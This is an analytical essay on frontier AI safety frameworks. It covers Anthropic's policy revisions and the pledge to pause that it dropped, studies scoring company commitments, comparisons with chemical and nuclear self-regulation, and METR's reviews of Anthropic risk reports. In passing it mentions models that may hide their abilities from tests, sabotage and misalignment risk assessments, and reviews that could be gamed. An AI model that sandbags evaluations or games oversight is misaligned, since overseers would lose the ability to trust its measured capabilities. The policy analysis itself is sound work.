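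Anthropic already comes close to this. It has published a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked, for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Anthropic's two written summaries of the revision made only three of the five clear. But a redline does not distinguish important edits from trivial ones or show whether a promise has become stronger or weaker, so Zhu is too generous in saying that one would satisfy the proposed duty. Anthropic also did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

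There is less evidence that longer lists help. Companies that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes silent, with a rank correlation of −0.58 across the eight revisions. But the correlation weakens to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. Lists did slightly better than prose (61% of changes silent against 70%), but the difference could easily be chance. The share of silent changes also did not fall after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It was 60% in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones, though these are too few revisions to show much.

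The duty would take companies little staff time, since they have both versions. They would probably object more to writing "weaker" beside their own changes, where critics and lawyers could quote it. That would give them a reason to argue that borderline changes were not material. An official could check the list by comparing the two texts, and the EU's AI Office already receives updated frameworks within five business days. The public could do the same only if the old versions stayed available. Anthropic publishes a change log for its compliance document but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the log against them.

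### How much do the frameworks promise?

Even a framework that never changed might promise very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving higher marks for firm promises than for statements about what a company might consider. Identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process counted equally towards the overall score.

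Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are so low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that older industries took decades to reach. It is more useful to compare them with the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion, which would be 54%. Companies could therefore promise a good deal more without inventing new commitments.

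Companies could improve most by copying one another in governance, where the median score was 20% and the hypothetical company would score 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit, although it is routine in banking. Even the hypothetical company would score only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has good methods yet. Nine companies scored zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

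Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to holding them to account, because phrases such as "as appropriate" leave outsiders little to check. The point about accountability is well supported, but the claim about learning goes beyond their evidence, since they read the frameworks without observing whether anyone inside a company learned from them.

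The scores measure only what companies write down, which may be more or less than they do. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from outside the five companies with the most capable models. Smaller companies may have better ideas, but they can also promise more because they are less likely to build a model that would require them to act on the promise. One of them, G42, came third overall with 24%. SaferAI, the organization behind the study, helped G42 with its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The study also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since replaced.

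xAI is the clearest case they give of a company departing from its text. It had committed to sharing the results of its tests, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report in which companies normally do this. Its draft framework from February had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. In August xAI published its final framework without those thresholds, and with no account of what it had changed. The earlier text was only a draft, and xAI may have had other reasons to revise it. Still, removing a limit a month after releasing a model that exceeded it is fairly strong evidence that the limit was not constraining the company.

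### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies keep their promises more generally, using an earlier set of commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the model weights, share information about risks and watermark AI-generated images and audio.

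Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The table shows these results beside the framework scores. The two columns use different scales, so only the order of the companies is comparable.

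| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | White House score (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | Did not sign |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind / Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | Did not sign |
| Naver | 10% | Did not sign |
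| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on both measures. Companies that promise more may also do more, but both studies also give companies higher scores for publishing a lot. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments.

Secrecy matters most when interpreting the score for the security of model weights, which had the lowest average. The detailed results put it at 23% and the abstract at 17%, because the detailed table gives Palantir full marks while the paper elsewhere lists it among the companies with none. Both figures are poor, but they may understate the companies' security, since a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but this overstates performance because half of the companies made no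 audio or image models and passed automatically. The average among the rest was 84%.

Some of the promises were also too vague to test. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, so Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

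They also used only the companies' own disclosures, not leaks or journalism. This was fair to the companies, since each controlled what it published. But a company seldom publishes evidence that it has broken a promise, so the method can show that evidence of compliance is missing but will rarely uncover a breach.

A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group was already doing more of what the White House asked. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed, or compare the signatories with similar companies that never signed.

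Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they have done to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its promises. Such reports would make checking easier, but they would still be the company's own account. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who report flaws but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

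## What goes wrong when one document must satisfy several audiences?

The readers of a framework want different things from it. Critics and cautious rivals want a promise that the company can't easily escape. The company's testers must be able to report that a model is dangerous without causing a crisis, and its managers need goals that staff can reach. Anthropic's promise to pause had to satisfy all of them. The company's decision to drop it in February 2026, and the argument that followed, show in unusual detail how these needs conflict.

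### The promise and its exceptions

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point out that the financial promise had disappeared by March 2025. None of the other four frameworks they reviewed had mentioned planning for a pause.

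The promise to pause always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how it grew. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

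The policy also said Anthropic could revise it, but many people took the promise as firm, partly because employees described it that way. One of them, Evan Hubinger, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on whether they would. By April 2026 it stood at about 0%, though by then Anthropic had withdrawn the promise.

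Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, conceded much of the critics' case in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the first policy, and many employees' statements about it in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look much more ironclad than he now thinks sensible. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism. But he said no version had defined "commitment", and the early ones contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through".

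Thomas was answering Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who thought Anthropic had used a promise that looked firmer than it was to win over critics, recruits and governments that were then more willing to consider strict rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspected it had won over investors too. Thomas partly agreed about critics and recruits, and would not comment on fundraising. He disagreed about governments, because he thought the aim had been to show that such promises worked at a company, which would make them easier to put into law.

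### What Anthropic changed

Thomas said that staff could read early discussion of the new approach from January 2025, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months before it took effect. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME exclusive, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the text unanimously. Anthropic published it on February 24, 2026, the day it took effect.

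Anthropic and its employees did not all give the same main reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) emphasizes the danger of letting less careful rivals take the lead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, likewise told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old policy's design. He did not think catastrophic risk from current models was high, and he had for some time thought the prospects for strong regulation were poor.

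Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure and defined the safeguards for its higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That is a good argument for openness, since outsiders would have found it much harder to notice Anthropic quietly weakening the safeguards.

| | Before (version 2.2) | After (version 3.0) |
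|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Pause, unless the exception for competitors applied | No general duty to pause; delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Help for novices with biological or chemical weapons | Safeguards of the third safety level | The same safeguards or stronger, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at the next level | Recommended for the whole industry |
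| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being full automation of an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold: two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year |
| Plans for new safeguards | Broad standards for higher levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of goals that Anthropic can change |
| Reports on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

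Anthropic kept most of its internal governance measures. It still has a Responsible Scaling Officer and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, and it still promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. It also still has a yearly outside review, but this checks only whether the company followed its own procedures, so a company could pass even if its models were dangerous.

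Williams and Freund explain that before the revision, Anthropic started from strict requirements for future safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from looser requirements and tightens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz adds that the old exception assumed a rival had already created most of the danger, so Anthropic would add little to it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold.

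### The price of admitting danger

Under the old policy, it would have been especially disruptive for Anthropic to find that a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons, or that it could dramatically accelerate AI research. Karnofsky understood either finding to require protection against state-backed attackers. He thought Anthropic could achieve this in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years.

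Karnofsky therefore felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked these capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments. His account of the pressure is credible because it reflects badly on his employer, but it also supports the change he wanted, and nobody outside the company has been able to compare its early estimates with its published ones.

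A simple model shows how such pressure could affect an honest company. Let *p* be the probability the company assigns to its model having crossed a threshold, *L* its loss if it wrongly stays silent, and *D* its cost of declaring the threshold crossed. *L* might include a disaster, lawsuits and disgrace, while *D* might include a pause and lost customers. Staying silent costs *pL* on average, so the company declares when

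*pL > D*, or equivalently *p > D/L*.

The numbers below are illustrative, with *L* fixed at 100.

| Cost of declaring (*D*) | The company declares if *p* is above | A model with *p* = 50% | What outsiders can infer from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | Declared | The company puts the probability at 20% or less |
| 80 | 80% | Not declared | The company puts the probability at 80% or less |
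| 120 | Never declares | Not declared | Nothing |

In this example, the company with *D* at 80 says nothing about a model that is as likely as not to be over the line, even though no one lies about *p*. Outsiders are wrong to take its silence as reassurance. If people at the company can also bias their estimates of *p* downward, a higher *D* gives them more reason to do so, since keeping *p* below the cutoff avoids a loss of 80 rather than 20.

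Anthropic addressed this by lowering *D*. The company no longer has to pause just because it finds that a model is dangerous, and Karnofsky expects this to make its risk reports more honest. But the requirement to pause also restrained development. With *D* at 20, the company declares the model with *p* at 50% dangerous and can keep building it. The public knows more, but is safer only if somebody acts on the declaration.

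Williams and Freund doubt that a declaration alone would have much effect. They think a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying the release would not provoke the same reaction as a pause. Chris Painter of METR told TIME he was concerned about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

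If *D* stays at 80 but *L* rises to 400, the cutoff falls back to 20% and the pause still goes ahead. This would require a regulator or whistleblower who could discover that the company had kept quiet, and a heavy penalty if they did. A company could also lower *D* without weakening the promise by saving money for a pause. Anthropic committed to do this in 2023 but later removed the commitment from its policy. An independent body could instead estimate *p*, although the company would still control much of the evidence.

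Anthropic's record loosely fits the model. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards without proof that it needed them. The safeguards were costly but feasible, so admitting uncertainty did not threaten the business.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in its new policy. It had little to gain by escaping the rule, although the timing looks bad. Crossing the threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, and it had already published a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 that addressed much of this.

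On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a safety report saying it did not consider the model to have met the remaining AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first describes a single model and the second describes the direction of the company's research.

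This threshold developed from the earlier upper threshold, which might have forced a pause. Anthropic declared it met based on a forecast, nine months after removing the pause as a possible consequence, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument. But the planned share sale had also raised *L*, because Anthropic could be liable to investors, and might have lowered *D*, because investors might be enthusiastic.

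The definition had also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but a slowdown in other sources of progress keeps overall progress from accelerating. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". When a company is unsure what counts as crossing a line, it cannot determine what *p* should be from the fact that declaring has few drawbacks.

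### Confidence the tests cannot support

Collman and colleagues think the frameworks conceal this uncertainty. They insert the missing qualification into sentences from several frameworks, adding "we believe", for example, to Anthropic's statement that its second level of safeguards was appropriate for all its current models. This small change matters because a test can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model may do badly because the testers asked in the wrong way, or because it was hiding what it could do. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability, and doesn't prove that the model is safe.

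Collman and colleagues also criticize how companies handle dangers that nobody has listed. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk, but the same policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not understand the subject well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that companies should assign a poorly understood danger a wide range of probabilities rather than leave it out. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including an allowance for surprises, and stop when it exceeds the benefits. They note that oil companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to find hazards they had not anticipated.

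If they are right, lowering *D* will not make companies candid. An honest estimate of total risk could frighten investors and lead politicians to question whether the company should exist, regardless of its framework's rules on pausing. Collman and colleagues suspect this pressure is why none of the frameworks provides for such estimates. That is plausible, but there is also an innocent explanation. An estimate of the chance that an unprecedented technology causes a catastrophe may be little more than a guess, and publishing it to a decimal place could create more false confidence than leaving it out. Collman and colleagues reply that a guess is still useful if the company states it openly and updates it, since critics can then challenge it.

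These criticisms concern Anthropic's March 2025 policy, and the company has since addressed some of them. It now promises to assess overall risk and to admit when it thinks a model is significantly dangerous, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It has stopped specifying detailed safeguards for abilities that no model yet has. But it still does not have to express the risk as a probability, and the executives who decide whether to proceed also approve the risk report.

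### Goals that outsiders can recognize

A framework that has to impress outsiders needs goals they can recognize, which are not always the goals that reduce risk most. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required a full round of tests every three months. According to the changelog in version 3.0 of the policy, this deadline forced teams to run tests frequently when they could have been improving their methods and making the tests more thorough. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months.

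Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows the problem on a small scale. The company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and said the extra time had produced better results. It also said that some tests had omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A missed deadline is easy to spot, but weak testing is probably more dangerous because it can make a model look harmless.

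Security followed a similar pattern on a larger scale, if Karnofsky was right to worry that protecting the model weights drew effort from duller work. The weights are an obvious thing to guard, since anyone who steals them gets the model without the company's filters. RAND's numbered security levels also give outsiders a convenient standard to demand. Outsiders rarely campaign for routine work such as promptly updating the software on company laptops.

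Anthropic's reasoning gives some support to his worry. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. It explained that the main biological danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. On that view, protecting the model's weights from theft was a secondary defence against the threat that had triggered the requirement. Anthropic could still reasonably want that protection in place early, because later models would be more valuable to steal and security takes a long time to build.

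The timing also looks suspicious, because the company narrowed a requirement in the same month it had to meet that requirement. Karnofsky thought that stopping determined insiders had been an unrealistic goal in the time available. If he was right, the clarification was sensible but should have come earlier.

The roadmap Anthropic introduced in 2026 was meant to correct this by starting from what people at the company thought was useful and achievable. Karnofsky says his team asked who would have to be involved in each goal and whether those people believed they could do it. The results so far are encouraging but limited. One goal was to find jailbreaks for the company's chemical and biological filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it built an automated system to do this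 and completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early.

This supports Karnofsky's view that a public goal can work without the threat of a pause, since Anthropic had only moderate confidence in February that it would succeed. However, Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and it was working on the kind of safeguard it knew best. Another goal, completed by April, was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security. Launching a project is much easier than making a company secure, and a moonshot is the kind of goal that attracts outsiders' attention. Anthropic has since replaced this goal with more detailed ones for the projects, which should be a better test.

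### Trust and the freedom to change course

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would like the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for everyone to pause, but he thought that doing so merely because an old document required it would look like self-sabotage. Mowshowitz says that practically nobody wanted Anthropic to keep the promise even where a pause made no sense. Both complain that people had relied on the promise, and think the company should face consequences for breaking it.

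Karnofsky replies that when he and METR developed the idea of frameworks in 2023, a large voluntary pause was not one of the main goals. Their aims were close to the hopes Anthropic later described for its own policy. He thinks a binding promise helps only if its author foresees the future correctly. A promise based on a wrong forecast, he says, diverts safety staff from more useful work and tempts people to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. It can also make colleagues resent safety rules in general. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad.

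Mowshowitz argued that the commitments had value only because of that assumption. No court could enforce them, so the only penalty for breaking them was people's anger. If everyone had followed Karnofsky's advice and calmly assessed the new policy, the old one would have restrained nobody. A colleague of Karnofsky's had described the new policy as an attempt to find out which firm commitments work best in a less favourable political climate. Habryka made a related objection to this, arguing that a company cannot find this out by experimenting, because a commitment it is prepared to swap for another is not firm.

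Both arguments are sound, and no wording fully satisfies both. If a company can withdraw a promise without consequences, a rival should treat it as a statement of what the company currently expects to do. But a company that would be ruined by withdrawing a promise will either keep it even when it is mistaken or never make an ambitious one. Anthropic's old policy was somewhere in between. Changing it took a year and provoked a great deal of anger, so "revisable at will" overstates how easy it was to change. But the people who slowed the change were mostly inside the company, and the outsiders who had relied on the promise had no say.

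Williams and Freund weigh three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, but it would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose the ability to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception for competitors when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in return. They prefer the last option, although their first reaction to the revision was negative. They had never thought a pause very likely, so they felt they had lost less than other critics did.

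Karnofsky considered a fourth option, preparing the new policy but holding it in reserve until the old one became impossible to follow. He admits this might have been reasonable, but he decided against it because safety teams would have had two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around whatever would make the risk very low. He also thought a last-minute change would look much worse to rivals than one made on principle. Mowshowitz also preferred an early announcement to a silent change just before a release, but Zhu found that the announcement left many of the changes unclear or unmentioned.

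A company runs little risk of regretting a firm promise if the promise doesn't depend on predicting which safeguards will work in three years. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. But a company can spend the money and hold the vote without becoming any safer. A company could also promise public notice before it changes its policy. Employees saw drafts of the 2026 policy for months. If the public had seen one for even a few weeks, critics could have objected before the text was final, and Anthropic would still have been free to revise the policy.

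Law would ease the conflict more than any of these, because it could bind competitors as well. Karnofsky believes the revision sends regulators the accurate message that companies will not keep risks low on their own, so governments can't leave it to them. Williams and Freund answer that a company whose main excuse is the lack of regulation should be campaigning harder for it. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes went further, saying that Amodei spent years publicly dismissing the idea of a pause and then cited the lack of political will for one as if he had not contributed to it. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, which partly answers this criticism, but this was seven months after the company dropped the promise.

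The argument extended to word choice. After the revision, Kaplan said that Anthropic was "committed" to matching its competitors if they were all transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz objected that the company had lost the right to use the word. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz insisted on "intending". "Intending" more accurately describes what a reader can rely on, since Anthropic can change the policy that contains the commitment.

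In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's share filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own. A month later, the company did slow down, at least in part. On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is close to the condition under which the company had promised in 2023 to pause.

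The decision supports Karnofsky's side but, like the delay of Mythos, does little to help outsiders predict what Anthropic will do next. A company that halts general releases can also still train models and use them internally. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Whether he has to will depend on how long this pause lasts and what it covers.

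## When do rules adopted for appearance come to bind?

No rule required Anthropic to pause the general release of its new models in November 2026. Older industries make it easier to study whether voluntary rules ever come to constrain the companies that write them, because researchers have had decades to compare promises with results.

### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body with about 180 members, had responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such codes across industries, observes that trade associations police their members'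 environmental practices only where the public and the government distrust the industry.

Every member had to adopt Responsible Care, which covered more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. A company could therefore meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

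King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they scored each facility against others like it:

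*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size and sector*

King and Lenox found no evidence that members' scores fell faster than other companies' scores, as they should have if Responsible Care worked. They also found that companies were more likely to belong if they were large, well known or dirtier than others in their sector. These companies had the most to gain from a better reputation. King and Lenox suggest that shared membership can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones when all display the same standard.

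The programme covered more than toxic releases, and comparing members with non-members would miss any improvement that spread to the whole industry. Still, the industry later changed the programme's design in the direction the study implied. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. He thinks effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, and usually on impartial checks by third parties.

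American nuclear operators had built a much stricter system. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Its early leaders came largely from the US nuclear navy, which had a demanding safety culture. INPO sends teams to inspect and grade each plant. The standard account is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the operators' fear that another accident at any plant could close all of them. Rees describes annual meetings at which chief executives learned, in front of their peers, how their plants had done. The industry's insurer also took INPO's findings into account, so a bad grade could cost an operator money.

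The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant, stood behind INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of an operator, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. An executive who ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

INPO's success is hard to measure because the commission tightened its own rules over the same period. INPO also had an advantage that AI companies lack, since most utilities had local monopolies and an operator therefore lost little by helping another improve.

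### From talk to practice

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to look for their own violations and report them. Factories were more likely to keep this promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, or if they had made it without an explicit threat. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record.

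Innes and Sam found that companies that joined the EPA's 33/50 programme faced fewer inspections afterwards. If volunteering reduces the scrutiny a company faces, it weakens one of the incentives for volunteers to keep their word. On the other hand, Short and Toffel give some reason to think that Anthropic, which published a framework before any government had asked for one, is more likely to keep its commitments than a company that published one to meet a summit deadline.

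Outsiders without legal powers can sometimes press organizations to follow rules they adopted for appearance. In 2003, ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, voluntary rules for assessing the environmental and social harm from large projects they finance, such as dams and pipelines. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) traces how banks that had adopted the principles largely for their reputations came to be held to them. Campaigners judged the banks against their stated commitments, and the banks found it increasingly awkward to treat the principles as just for show. The study is better evidence of how bankers and campaigners came to talk about the principles than of whether the projects did less harm.

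In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that a company that describes itself as more responsible than it is gives its staff and critics an ideal to work towards. Insisting that companies say only what they already do would take this ideal away. On this view, Mowshowitz's demand that Anthropic write "intending" instead of "committed" has a drawback, because "committed" is more useful to an employee arguing for a safeguard.

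The usual reply is that talk can also replace practice, because an audience that has heard what it wanted may stop asking for more. The Swedish politicians Brunsson describes dropped their promised school only after the election, when it was too late for voters to stop them. The banks were more exposed to criticism because campaigners could quote the principles each time a bank made a new loan. AI companies resemble the banks because they release models every few months, but critics can use a promise against a company only if they can find out whether the company kept it.

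These cases suggest four conditions under which a rule adopted for appearance is likely to bind.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None; companies assessed themselves | Regular visits by inspectors from outside the company | Extensive at Anthropic, by invitation |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Insurance costs, and a regulator able to close plants | Fines under some laws; evaluators cannot stop a release |
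| Insiders who believe in the rule | Workshops and meetings to spread new norms | Leaders from the nuclear navy | Many, at least at Anthropic |
| Visible comparison | Private pressure on laggards | Grades known to other chief executives | Outsiders compare the texts, but there is no shared measure of safety |

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. METR welcomed the exercise but warned that its own methods would fail if a developer tried to game the review.

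In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's argument, in its February risk report, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do the research alone.

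METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A reader of the published summary could have questioned the sample size, but catching the miscount required seeing the underlying answers.

Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In it, Claude reviewed one of the risk assessments. Such a review may catch errors, but it is hardly an outside inspection. The company's trustees could have requested an external review of the whole report, but had not, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR instead reviewed two sections, under very different terms for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the first, on misaligned models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only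 from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it cut nothing.

For the second section, on AI that automates research, METR had access to a large amount of internal data, which exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

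The exact number mattered because a doubling of the pace of progress is Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since it was consistent with the company's central estimate. But it left out the doubt, so a reader would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own staff did. Zhu's method of comparing published texts could not have found this difference.

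### What METR saw, and what it could show

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, November 5. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

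Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR compared how fast these scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before.

| What METR compared | Pace since October 2025 (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
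| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Access to unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. Even with that access, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending heavily on the analyst's assumptions. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

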